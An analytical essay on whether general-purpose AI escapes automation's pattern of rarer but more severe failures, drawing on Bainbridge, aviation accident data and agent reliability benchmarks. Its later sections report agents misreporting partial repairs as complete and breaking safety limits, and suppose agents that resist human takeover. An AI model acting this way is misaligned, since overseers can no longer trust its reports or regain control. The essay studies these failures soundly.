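# Does general-purpose AI escape automation's pattern of rarer but more severe failures?

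## The pattern in classical automation, and what escaping it would mean

Automation is the transfer of a task from a person to a machine. Over the last century, engineers have automated chemical plants, power networks and aircraft cockpits. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have noticed that the machine usually fails less often than the person did, but that the remaining failures tend to be harder to handle, and some are larger. In this rare-but-severe pattern, automation lowers the number of failures per use, while the average harm per failure rises.

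General-purpose AI may or may not follow this pattern. The term covers systems that can take on many kinds of task without being designed for each one. Today they are usually built on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text. Such a system is called an agent when it carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as files, browsers or databases. Optimists can argue that the pattern arose because older machines were too rigid to cope with surprises, so flexible ones will not reproduce it. Pessimists can answer that flexibility mostly tempts people to hand over more tasks. To judge who is right, we need to know why the pattern arises.

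### Why reliable machines leave people unprepared

The standard explanation comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Her quarrel was with designers who saw the human operator as unreliable and wanted to eliminate the role. Her reasoning comes apart into four premises, though the numbering is not hers:

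1. Designers automate what they can specify.
2. They leave what they cannot specify to a human.
3. The human's skill and attention decay as the machine grows reliable.
4. People come to rely on the machine for more.

If all four hold, the failures that remain reach someone who is not ready for them.

Bainbridge acknowledged that when designers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person, considering more dimensions and using more exact criteria. Much of a plant's normal operation is predictable enough to specify this way. Start-up and abnormal conditions may not be, and in her example the operator handles those manually.

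A designer who tries to get rid of the operator still leaves the operator the tasks the designer "cannot think how to automate", usually with little thought about how to support that work. It consists of watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Watching is hard because the company installed the computer to do the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to check it. A person cannot follow the computer's rules in real time and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Taking over is even harder. Something is probably wrong with the plant by then, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation tends to make operators less skilled and busier.

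Operators become less ready to take over when automation runs the plant. Their manual skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner, overshooting and correcting until it oscillates. Their knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to work this out, but someone who must take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

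Attention is the hardest problem to fix. Bainbridge cited vigilance research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks, and operators do not closely watch a system that has run well for a long time. Making them keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also worried that an automated plant depends on skills its first supervisors learned by running it by hand, which their successors will never acquire.

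The fourth premise has the least support in the paper itself. Bainbridge says that people monitor a system less closely when it works, which is a claim about attention. The idea that they then give the machine more to do is a natural extension, but mostly a later one. Operators also don't always rely on automation. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.

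Unprepared operators also don't necessarily mean severe failures. Bainbridge counts no accidents, and an unprepared operator might still face only minor problems. But her paper does describe one way automation can directly make failures more severe. An automatic controller compensates for a developing fault, which can "camouflage" the fault until the trend is beyond control, so the operator discovers it late, when it has fully developed.

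Laboratory experiments support part of this. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the machine did more of the work at a given stage or took on later stages, in a sequence that runs from gathering and analysing information to choosing an action and carrying it out. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each one and computed a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. More automation correlated with better performance while the automation worked (+0.51 across 16 experiments), but with worse performance when it failed and participants had to resume the task by hand (−0.34 across nine). The difference was largest when the machine moved from analysing information to choosing the action, where the correlation with manual performance after a failure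 was −0.90, though that figure is based on very few experiments.

Most of the participants were students, and the experimenters decided when the automation would fail. The results therefore show how well people recover from a breakdown, but not how often real systems break down or how much harm they do when that happens. Jamieson and Skraaning raise the more basic question of whether experiments of this kind, including these 18, can predict performance in complex workplaces, where they consider system behaviour essentially unpredictable. Accident records are the obvious alternative, but interpreting them requires separating how often failures happen from how severe they are.

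### Full escape, partial escape and worsening

The expected harm of using a system once is the product of two numbers:

harm per use = failure rate × conditional severity

The failure rate is the share of uses that end in a failure. Conditional severity is the average harm per failure. In the rare-but-severe pattern, automation lowers the failure rate but raises conditional severity, so it can make things better or worse overall.

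Suppose that the failure rate has fallen. If conditional severity does not rise, the system has made a full escape from the pattern. If severity rises but total harm per use still falls, the escape is partial. If severity rises so much that total harm per use goes up as well, the result is a worsening. (A machine that fails more often than the person it replaced falls outside this scheme. It is just a worse worker.)

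A hypothetical case shows how much these outcomes can differ. People carry out a million tasks and fail at 1,000 of them, and each failure costs 100 dollars on average. A machine then takes over and fails only 50 times.

| | Failures per million tasks | Average cost of a failure | Total cost | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1,000 | 100 dollars | 100,000 dollars | 10 cents |
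| Full escape | 50 | 100 dollars | 5,000 dollars | 0.5 cents |
| Partial escape | 50 | 1,000 dollars | 50,000 dollars | 5 cents |
| Worsening | 50 | 5,000 dollars | 250,000 dollars | 25 cents |

Failures are twenty times rarer in all three automated cases, so average severity can grow up to twentyfold, to 2,000 dollars, before the machine does more harm than the people did. By failure count alone, every row shows the same 95% improvement.

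The partial escape in the table could happen without any failure getting worse. Suppose 950 of the original failures were slips costing about 53 dollars each and the other 50 were accidents costing 1,000 dollars each, which gives the same average of about 100 dollars. If the machine prevents every slip but no accidents, the average cost of a failure rises tenfold, only because the cheap failures are gone. A rise in conditional severity is therefore weak evidence of damage by itself.

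Removing failures from a fixed set can only lower their total cost. If the total rises to 250,000 dollars, either the remaining failures became more expensive or new ones appeared. The remaining failures could become more expensive if, for example, operators lost the skill to contain faults.

### Aviation as a counterexample

Commercial aviation has automated heavily and has a long accident record. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 2,219 accidents from 1959 to 2025, with 30,434 deaths on board. Of these, 306 accidents and 1,115 deaths occurred from 2016 to 2025. By subtraction, accidents before 2016 killed an average of about 15 people on board, compared with 3.6 since then. The share of accidents that were fatal fell from about a third to a tenth.

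Boeing leaves out hostile acts and the June 2025 crash of Air India flight 171, whose cause investigators had not yet determined. Including the 241 deaths on board that flight raises the recent average only to about 4.4. The comparison could also be distorted if airlines in the 1960s left more minor accidents unreported. That should affect deaths per fatal accident less, and those also fell, from about 48 to 36 (or 42 with Air India included).

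The accident rate fell over the same period. The Flight Safety Foundation, using Boeing's data, puts the fatal accident rate at more than 35 per million departures in 1959 and under five by 1969, and it has continued to fall since. Because both the rate and the severity fell, the record meets the definition of a full escape.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to automation. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations by cockpit technology and gives a ten-year average of fatal accidents per million flights for each. For the second generation, which had more elaborate autopilots, the last figure Airbus gives is 1.11. The rate is 0.14 for the third, which added electronic displays and terrain warnings, and 0.04 for the fourth, in which computers keep the aircraft within safe limits of flight. The accidents that became less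 frequent were the kinds each technology targeted. Crashes into terrain by aircraft under control dropped by 87% from the second generation to the third, and losses of control in flight dropped by 91% from the third to the fourth.

That is decent evidence that automation prevented accidents. The figures cover Western-built jets from many makers, but they come from Airbus, which has a stake in the comparison because its own aircraft made 79% of the fourth generation's flights in 2025. Newer aircraft may also differ from older ones in who flies them and where. Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture. The steepest fall, in the 1960s, came before the electronic cockpits of the 1980s.

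Perhaps the skill decay that Bainbridge described is real, but aviation has offset it by investing in training. That would reconcile the aviation record with the four premises. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She recommended simulators for skills that people must keep but seldom use. Airlines did invest in their people, and by Airbus' account, training in how crews work together became standard in the 1980s. The accident totals cannot confirm that this offset the decay, since they do not show what would have happened without the training. They do show that the rare-but-severe pattern is a tendency an industry can overcome, rather than a law.

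A single year of data can mislead in either direction. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports that the accident rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights in 2025, while deaths on board rose from 244 to 394. Those figures fit the pattern of rarer but more severe failures, but two crashes accounted for over 77% of the deaths. Over the longer run, fatal accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights (2012–2016) to one per 5.6 million (2021–2025). When a few events cause most of the harm, it takes many years of data to estimate how severe failures are when they happen, and general-purpose AI does not yet have that much data.

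### Harm per use and harm per year

A society also cares about the total, and the total depends on how much people use the system:

harm per year = uses per year × harm per use

In aviation, the fatal accident rate has fallen by more than enough to offset the growth in flights. According to Boeing, the rate fell by 60% between the last two decades while departures rose by 22%. Together, these changes imply about half as many fatal accidents, which is what Boeing reports. Growth can be much harder to offset. Airbus counts 1.8 million flights in 1965 and 35.2 million in 2025, so at a constant accident rate the number of accidents per year would have grown nearly twentyfold.

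In the partial escape above, harm fell from 10 cents per task to 5. If the machine is cheap enough that people now run three million tasks a year instead of one million, yearly harm rises from 100,000 dollars to 150,000. Whether that is a bad result depends on what would otherwise have happened to the extra two million tasks. If people would have done them by hand, at 10 cents of harm each, the machine has still halved the damage. If nobody would have done them, the harm from them is new, and so are any benefits. Someone who claims that AI is making the world safer and someone who claims the opposite may therefore both have correct numbers, because one is measuring harm per use and the other harm per year. Software costs far less to copy than an airliner, so the gap between the two measures could grow wider for AI than it did for flying.

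### Which premises general-purpose AI changes

The hopeful case starts with the first premise, that designers automate what they can specify. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that older software easily automates what people can specify, while the newer kind easily automates what they can verify. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Karpathy explains that developers set an objective and training searches for a neural network that does well on it. Nobody has to write out the rules or foresee each case. This approach works best where the system can practise, which requires a task that it can restart, attempt many times efficiently, and have scored automatically.

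If that is right, the operating envelope (the range of conditions for which designers built and tested a system) may no longer be as sharply defined as it was in a process plant. But Karpathy's contrast only moves the limit of automation. The tasks left over are now those whose results nobody can check easily, and O'Reilly warns that verification may turn out to be harder than training the models.

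The claim that AI can handle edge cases itself challenges the second premise, that humans are left with the tasks automation can't do. Edge cases are the rare situations near or beyond the limits of what designers foresaw, and in Bainbridge's plant the operator had to handle them. A system that can work out a sensible response to a surprise needs to hand over control less often, so people less often have to take over unprepared.

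In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw the opposite conclusion from the same flexibility. Because agents do not need step-by-step instructions, nobody can list in advance everything they might do or get wrong. Testing before release therefore cannot cover all the possible failures, so people have to supervise the agent while it runs. On this view, the work left over for people returns as oversight. Both claims can be true of the same system if it resolves most surprises by itself and mishandles a few that nobody thought to test.

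Critics focus on the last two premises, decaying readiness and growing reliance. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony directly to agents, arguing that the people who supervise them lose skill and come to approve requests without much attention. Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, describe how people move from producing work to evaluating it, and how the tools make easy tasks easier and hard ones harder. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) adds that agents, unlike older machines, suggest next steps and take initiative, which leads people to hand over professional judgement faster. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) predicts that people will become passive overseers as agents grow more capable and receive more complex work.

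Much of these papers' case extends the human-factors tradition that Bainbridge helped to found, so they should not count as four independent findings. Simkute and colleagues mainly document lost productivity, which is very different from severe accidents. The argument is still serious, because its third and fourth premises don't depend on how the machine works inside. They require only that the machine be right often enough for people to stop checking.

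Other arguments add premises to Bainbridge's four. Delegation gives an agent permissions along with its task, and a mistake by an agent that can delete a database may do more damage than the same mistake in a chat window, however alert the supervisor. Silent failures extend her point about camouflage, since even a skilled and attentive person cannot react to a failure that gives no sign when it happens. Adversarial inputs, which are chosen to make the system fail, affect the failure rate, because a fault that ordinary use would trigger once in a million tasks can occur whenever an attacker wants it to. When many organisations run the same model, one flaw can produce correlated failures among all of them at once. These failures do not depend on an unprepared operator, so an AI system that needed no human standby, and therefore avoided the decay Bainbridge described, could still fail rarely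 and on a large scale.

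## Operating envelopes: whether general-purpose AI has limits it can fall off

An autopilot works within an operating envelope, a range of conditions that its designers chose and tested. One such condition is that its sensor readings agree. When they don't, the autopilot may disconnect, sound a warning and leave the flying to the pilots. For automated vehicles, engineers call the envelope an operational design domain, which sets out the kinds of road, speeds, weather and times of day that a driving system can handle. One system might handle only motorways in daylight.

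Nobody has drawn up an envelope of this kind for a general-purpose model. The simplest argument that AI fully escapes automation's pattern builds on that fact: if AI has no fixed limits, it cannot exceed them.

### Collapse, gradual decline and stretching

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, defines brittleness in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018) as a rapid collapse in performance when events push a system past its boundaries. The usual alternative is graceful degradation, where performance worsens gradually. A navigation program is brittle if it shows a blank screen when it loses its signal. It degrades gracefully if it falls back on a rougher estimate of the driver's position. Gradual decline tends to limit the severity of failures because people have time to step in while the errors are still small.

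Woods contrasts brittleness with a more demanding property, graceful extensibility, which is a system's ability to change how it works when a surprise takes it to its limits. His example is a hospital emergency department, which has to find new resources and reorder its priorities after a mass-casualty event. A system without this ability may keep compensating until it runs out of ways to respond, and then collapse. Bainbridge's controller, which hides a developing fault until nobody can contain it, behaves in much the same way. Smooth performance so far is therefore poor evidence that a system will fail gradually at its limit.

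In the abstract of a lecture, *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods complains that people keep playing down brittleness by saying that the next advance in AI will remove it. That history is a reason to distrust the same promise now, but not a conclusive one, since many of the earlier machines followed rules that people had written. Woods also argues that every system has boundaries because it has finite resources and works in a changing world. This argument is harder to dismiss, but it shows only that general-purpose AI has limits somewhere. Woods allows that a boundary can be "crisp or blurred", and general-purpose AI could still escape the pattern of rarer but more severe failures if its boundaries are blurred.

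### The argument that the edge disappears

The optimist's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Classical automation fails severely because it stops working abruptly at a sharp limit.
2. Nobody built general-purpose models for a fixed list of situations.
3. A system that nobody built for a fixed list has no sharp limit, so its performance declines gradually as situations get stranger.

If all this is right, failures on unfamiliar tasks should mostly be small ones.

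The first premise is only partly true. In Bainbridge's account, much of the difficulty arises because the person who takes over is unprepared, and the sharp limit only determines when they take over. A sharp limit can even help, because an autopilot that disconnects alerts the crew that it has stopped flying the aircraft, whereas people may keep relying on a machine that slowly gets worse without any signal.

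The second premise is true, but it may not help the optimist. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* why the classical definition of reliability does not carry over to AI agents. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Agents have no stated conditions, because they meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed at design time, and the software and data around them keep changing. But agents can still have limits that nobody has specified. A model's training is finite, so it covers a limited range of situations, and nobody can inspect the model to list them.

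The best theoretical support for the third premise comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things). His law of requisite variety, from the 1950s, holds that a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it must counter. In the simplest case, where no single response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome, the law is a matter of counting:

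number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

A controller with two responses that faces eight kinds of disturbance will leave at least four different outcomes. It needs eight responses to hold the outcome steady. A classical controller has few responses, so it will fail when it faces too many kinds of disturbance. A language model can produce an enormous range of plans, messages and programs.

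The blog post *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* applies the law to agents that look after software systems. The agents' complexity makes them suitable, in principle, for such a general control task, but it also makes the whole system harder for people to understand if it gets into a state that the agents can't handle.

But under Ashby's law, a large repertoire of responses is necessary, not sufficient. A model may be able to produce the right response and still select the wrong one. People can test whether models select well when conditions change.

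### What happens when conditions change a little

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each model as an agent on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

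Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The team then made the conditions worse in three ways. It injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls. It changed the format of data, for example by renaming the field "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. It also had another model, GPT-4o, reword each task five times in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. The robustness score for each change is the agent's accuracy under that change divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1.

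The group publishes the scores on a dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The last column shows the most accurate agent, which solved 80% of its tasks.

| | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest of 15 agents | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

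The results for changed formats support the optimistic view. A conventional program that expects a field called "flight_number" may stop working when somebody renames the field, but most of the agents performed almost as well after the format changes as before. General-purpose AI was supposed to fix this kind of brittleness, and to a large extent it has.

The results for faults are less impressive than they look. In the published pseudocode, the test program retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so an agent would see an error in only about 2% of its calls.

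Rewording did more damage. A score of 0.90 means that an agent that normally solves 80 out of 100 tasks solves 72 after the change. GPT-4o may have caused some of this loss. It was instructed to keep every detail, but any it dropped would count against the agent. The losses also depended on the task. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, while several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline setting leaves few valid actions, so a slight misreading does little harm. On an open-ended task, an agent that reads the question slightly differently may search for the wrong thing, and each later step builds on the mistake. If they are right, agents are most fragile on the open-ended tasks that set general-purpose AI apart from older automation.

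The last row of the table measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task, which engineers would take for granted in a flight computer. The score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. Outcomes varied even though the researchers had switched off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it. This makes the limit hard to map, because passing a test once doesn't guarantee passing it again. The Princeton team points out that a model's owner can keep it away from the tasks it fails only if it fails on the same ones each time.

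The variety that Ashby's law requires may be part of the cause. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so, and suspect this is because large models have more ways to do a task. The four most accurate agents have the highest scores for consistent outcomes on the dashboard, but any agent that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails will score high on this measure. This is why the least accurate agent, at 17% accuracy, scores 0.80.

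In the study, overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. This is weaker evidence of stagnation than it seems, because the overall score averages consistency, robustness and how well agents predict their own success, and many of the robustness scores started close to 1, with little room to rise. There was room to improve in handling reworded prompts and in consistency across repeated runs, and even the best agents still fall short on both.

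The study covers two benchmarks and uses only one scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) for each, so the results might differ with another scaffold. A language model judged how safely the agents behaved, which adds uncertainty to the safety scores but not to the scores above. Stronger models have come out since, and Princeton had not yet tested even Claude Opus 4.8.

However, the changes were small, which is the biggest gap in the evidence on whether performance declines gradually or drops suddenly. The team defined mild, medium and severe versions of the format changes but reports results for the medium one, and it left out larger changes such as a move to a new database structure. Accuracy at one level of disturbance cannot show how performance would change at higher levels. Finding out would require increasing the disturbance step by step until the agent fails.

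*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a literature review, describes two experiments that pushed models further. In a long-running simulation of a simple business, every model had some runs that went off course and never recovered. In a set of puzzles of adjustable difficulty, reasoning models reportedly suffered "complete accuracy collapse" above a certain level, though a critic disputes the method. Both experiments date from 2025 and used models that are now old. Still, the failures in the business simulation look much more like collapse than gradual decline, and they did not require unusual conditions.

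### Limits that are uneven and unmarked

The more common objection to the third premise is that AI has many limits, but they are irregular and nobody has documented them. A model may handle a hard task and fail on an easier one that looks similar. Researchers call this uneven ability "jagged", a term they credit to Karpathy.

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, looks for the smallest problems that a model gets wrong. His measure, the zero-error horizon, is the largest size up to which the model solves every problem. GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) had a horizon of 126 for multiplication, meaning that it correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126. But it answered 10,314 for 127 × 82, which is 10,414. Although the model can write code for complex fluid simulations, it also misjudged whether 11000 contains an odd or even number of ones, and accepted a string of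 eleven brackets as balanced, although a balanced string must have an even number.

These are striking errors, but Sato mostly had the model answer immediately and without tools. A calculator would remove the multiplication error if the model used it. The horizon also varies with how the instruction words the same question, ranging from 26 to 43 for one mid-sized model from the open Qwen2.5 family.

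Accuracy can stay high beyond the horizon. The largest Qwen2.5 model had a horizon of 42 and an accuracy of 98.6% on all products up to 99 × 99. It made about 137 errors in 9,801 problems, all of them beyond the horizon, where it was still right about 98% of the time. Anyone who tested a hundred of those harder problems at random would probably find one or two errors, and could easily find none. These scattered errors among mostly correct answers differ from both the sharp limit of classical automation and the smooth decline that the optimist predicts.

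*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) gives a partial explanation, based on a small network and an artificial task. The network had to predict features of the next board in a series. Those features depended partly on a sum that it could work out from the current board. The network learned to predict, but it learned the sum only patchily, which explained some of its failed predictions. If large models learn in a similar way, they may succeed at a complex task without having all the simpler skills it seems to require. The experiment did not test a large model, so it is limited evidence about them.

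Holes in a model's knowledge may also matter more than a benchmark suggests. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares that knowledge to pylons under a bridge, which is firm where they stand close together and sags where they are far apart. Suppose two-metre spans alternate with eight-metre spans. The average span is five metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). Similarly, a user whose tasks are spread evenly across the whole range will land in the poorly covered parts more often than a simple average of the gaps implies.

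### When an uneven limit would matter little

The optimist can reply that an uneven limit is harmless if it lies far enough out, and Gans's bridge supports this. Suppose a user who cannot see the pylons will cross only if the average span underfoot is below six metres. When the average is 6.8 metres, the user rightly stays off. Doubling the number of pylons halves the spans to one and four metres and the average underfoot to 3.4, so the user now crosses, and the unevenness no longer matters even though it is proportionally the same as before.

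Gans also calculates the error for irregular gaps. If λ is the density of points where the model has the correct answer, the gaps average 1/λ in length, but the gap containing a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. Under his assumptions about how fast correct answers vary between those points, the expected squared error is 1/(3λ). Doubling the density therefore halves this error, and at some density it becomes reasonable to use the model without knowing where its weak spots are.

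Rabanser and colleagues consider a similar reply, that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway, but accept it only for a model with perfect accuracy. That standard is too strict for this question, because even a full escape from automation's pattern does not require perfection.

However, the reply holds only if an error in a hole is about as harmful as an error anywhere else. In Gans's model, harm grows only with the squared error, so doubling the coverage always halves the harm. If a few wrong answers lead to irreversible actions, the average error is a poor measure of the harm.

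The optimist's case also depends on people continuing to use the model for tasks it does well. Suppose that 99% of the tasks people give a model are familiar and it fails on one in 100,000 of them, while the other 1% are strange and it fails on one in 100. A million tasks then produce about 110 failures, 100 of them on strange tasks. If the model becomes ten times better at strange tasks, the total drops to about 20. But if its reputation leads people to double the share of strange tasks while its abilities stay the same, the total rises to about 210. Training data are probably densest around the things people do most often, which favours the optimist as long as people keep using the model for those things.

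Also, a low failure count may not last once the people who help keep it low are gone. Woods argues that systems are more brittle than those in charge realise, and that they fail less often than they otherwise would because people step in to make up for the shortfalls. A company that has had no trouble with a closely supervised agent therefore has only limited evidence about how the agent would do without supervision.

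Organisations can also set their own, narrower limits on how AI is used. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated operating envelope and evidence. The envelope would specify the intended users, the expected inputs, tools and attacks, and how far conditions may drift. An airline could confine its agent to a few kinds of booking, and the τ-bench results suggest that agents cope better with rewording in such a setting. The airline would need new evidence after changing the model, the prompt or a tool, because any of these changes can invalidate earlier tests. It would also give up much of the generality that was supposed to make the envelope unnecessary.

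## Edge cases: whether AI that handles exceptions itself removes the dangerous handover

An airline that limits its AI agent to a few kinds of booking still has to decide what happens when a customer asks for something else. Classical automation hands such a case to a person, who, in Bainbridge's account, is unprepared for it.

Optimists can argue that AI removes most of this danger:

1. Classical failures turn severe when a machine passes an exception (a situation that its routine does not cover) to an unprepared human.
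2. Capable AI resolves most exceptions itself.
3. So fewer handovers take place, and fewer go wrong.

AI that handles exceptions itself can make failed handovers rarer even if, as critics argue, people's skills fade from lack of practice. If handovers become fifty times rarer and each one becomes ten times as likely to go wrong, failed handovers still become five times rarer.

Fewer handovers don't guarantee fewer failures, because an AI that handles exceptions itself will sometimes fail. Bad handovers also explain only some of the accidents that people blame on automation. One was the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which fewer handovers might have prevented. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew stalled an aircraft that could still fly. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, by contrast, the automatic system needed to disengage sooner,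 because it kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

### How well agents repair live software

The best measurements for the second premise come from software operations, the work of keeping online services running. Researchers can break a test system on purpose and see whether an agent fixes it.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 90 problems, in which they had to name the cause and then restore the service. The weakest combination of agent and model restored the service in 40.4% of runs, and the best in 78.5%. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken.

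Most of those problems resembled ones from earlier benchmarks, so the averages are a poor measure of how agents handle edge cases. Thirteen were new kinds of problem, including failing hardware and overloads that continue after their trigger has gone. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, restored service in 66.7% of runs on the problems taken from earlier benchmarks but only 41.0% on the new kinds. Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, managed 71.6% and 74.4%. But it both restored service and found the cause in only 28.2% of runs on the new kinds, so it often fixed a fault it had not correctly identified. Clark and colleagues saw agents do this by matching a symptom to a familiar remedy, or by trying something else when the fault persisted. Users are better off with such a repair than with an outage, but the cause may remain.

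*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave current models a stricter test. It planted faults in 20 tasks built on realistic business applications and gave each agent an hour. To pass, the agent had to restore the service to health while traffic continued, without touching anything outside its permitted scope, and the repair had to survive a restart or a repeat of the trigger. The best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time.

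The pass rate probably understates how agents would do on ordinary faults, because the team designed tasks around known weaknesses of leading models. The agents usually found the remedy fast, taking the first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. They carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 runs, but 41% of those runs still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, for example by raising a setting past its limit after already correcting it.

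Some tasks contained more than one fault. In 595 runs on these tasks, the agent made only part of the repair, and in 549 of those it declared the job complete. This is evidence against the second premise, which requires agents to recognize when they have not resolved an exception. If an agent wrongly reports a fault as fixed, nobody knows to take over.

Neither benchmark measures whether an agent calls for help at the right moment. This is a serious gap because an agent that failed on a third of hard faults would be a useful first responder if it always called an engineer when it failed, but dangerous if it always reported success.

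Knowing the cause does not guarantee the right repair either. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gave models the records of 302 incidents in an online shop and asked them to choose a repair. The strongest models named the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases but chose a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. For instance, a model might correctly trace a fault to the routing of web requests but restart the service instead of undoing a routing rule. Agents on a live system can notice that a restart did not help and try again, which may be why Clark and colleagues found higher repair rates, but retrying is safe only if the first attempt did no lasting damage.

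### Driving models that reason about unusual scenes

Roads constantly present new edge cases, such as an improvised detour around a construction site. Some newer driving systems use camera images to reason about the scene in words before choosing a manoeuvre. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such systems as particularly promising for rare and ambiguous situations, because they apply broad knowledge of the world to scenes that their driving data barely cover.

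In a construction-site example from *SteerVLA* (2026), a general model that handles images and text could roughly describe the scene but struggled to work out what the car should do next. SteerVLA, a model built for driving, described the scene and produced an instruction to go around the site. Its developers claim state-of-the-art performance in rare scenarios, although they picked the case studies themselves.

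*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports less favorable results on a dataset of unusual driving scenes. In 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model, the action the model carried out differed from the one it had reached by reasoning. Converting the reasoned actions directly into a path for the car improved the planning.

So the models often work out a better response than the one they execute. An optimist can fairly argue that understanding a strange scene is the hard part, that the models are better at it than their driving suggests, and that better engineering could link their understanding to their driving. Until it does, a sensible explanation from the model is poor evidence that the car will act sensibly.

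### Agents as first responders

Many software companies keep engineers on call, taking turns to answer alerts at any hour. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (August 2026), the software engineer Boris Tane proposes that AI agents replace them as first responders. The agents would investigate every alert, fix what they can and page a person only for "something genuinely novel", with the evidence already assembled.

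He argues that companies set their alarms to go off late because waking an engineer is expensive. If investigation by AI agents costs almost nothing, companies can check thousands of weak signals, such as a response time that has crept up by 3%, and catch faults while they are small. He also wants agents to check every software change before it goes live. If this works, AI would reduce the severity of failures as well as the number of handovers.

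For many repairs in Tane's plan, the agent would write a code change and attach its evidence, and an engineer would still accept or reject it. This handover would be much calmer than the one in Bainbridge's control room, because the engineer would judge a finished proposal rather than search for a cause in the middle of the night.

Tane suggests that doubters connect an agent to their noisiest alert for two weeks and count how often engineers reach a conclusion that the agent missed. This is an easy and sensible way to test how the agent handles false alarms, but the noisiest alert is unlikely to reveal a novel fault. Tane also has an interest in the outcome because he is building a product on the idea.

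Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, replied later that month in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects some companies to follow Tane's advice and the agents to resolve many incidents, but he doubts that the agents will call a person whenever there is a problem they can't solve. He fears an incident in which agents make a complex fault worse and keep trying to repair it, so that people arrive only after several failed attempts.

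People who take over from the agents would face a fault that was too hard for the agents, in a system the agents had changed. They would have to reconstruct what the agents did and might even have to fight them for control. Hochstein cites both Air France 447 and the 737 MAX as warnings about complex control systems, but the struggle for control looks much more like the 737 MAX.

The dispute therefore depends on whether an agent can recognise a novel problem before acting on it, because Tane's rule for paging people works only if it can. The partial repairs in *Incident-Arena* are evidence against him on this point, because the agents nearly always declared them complete.

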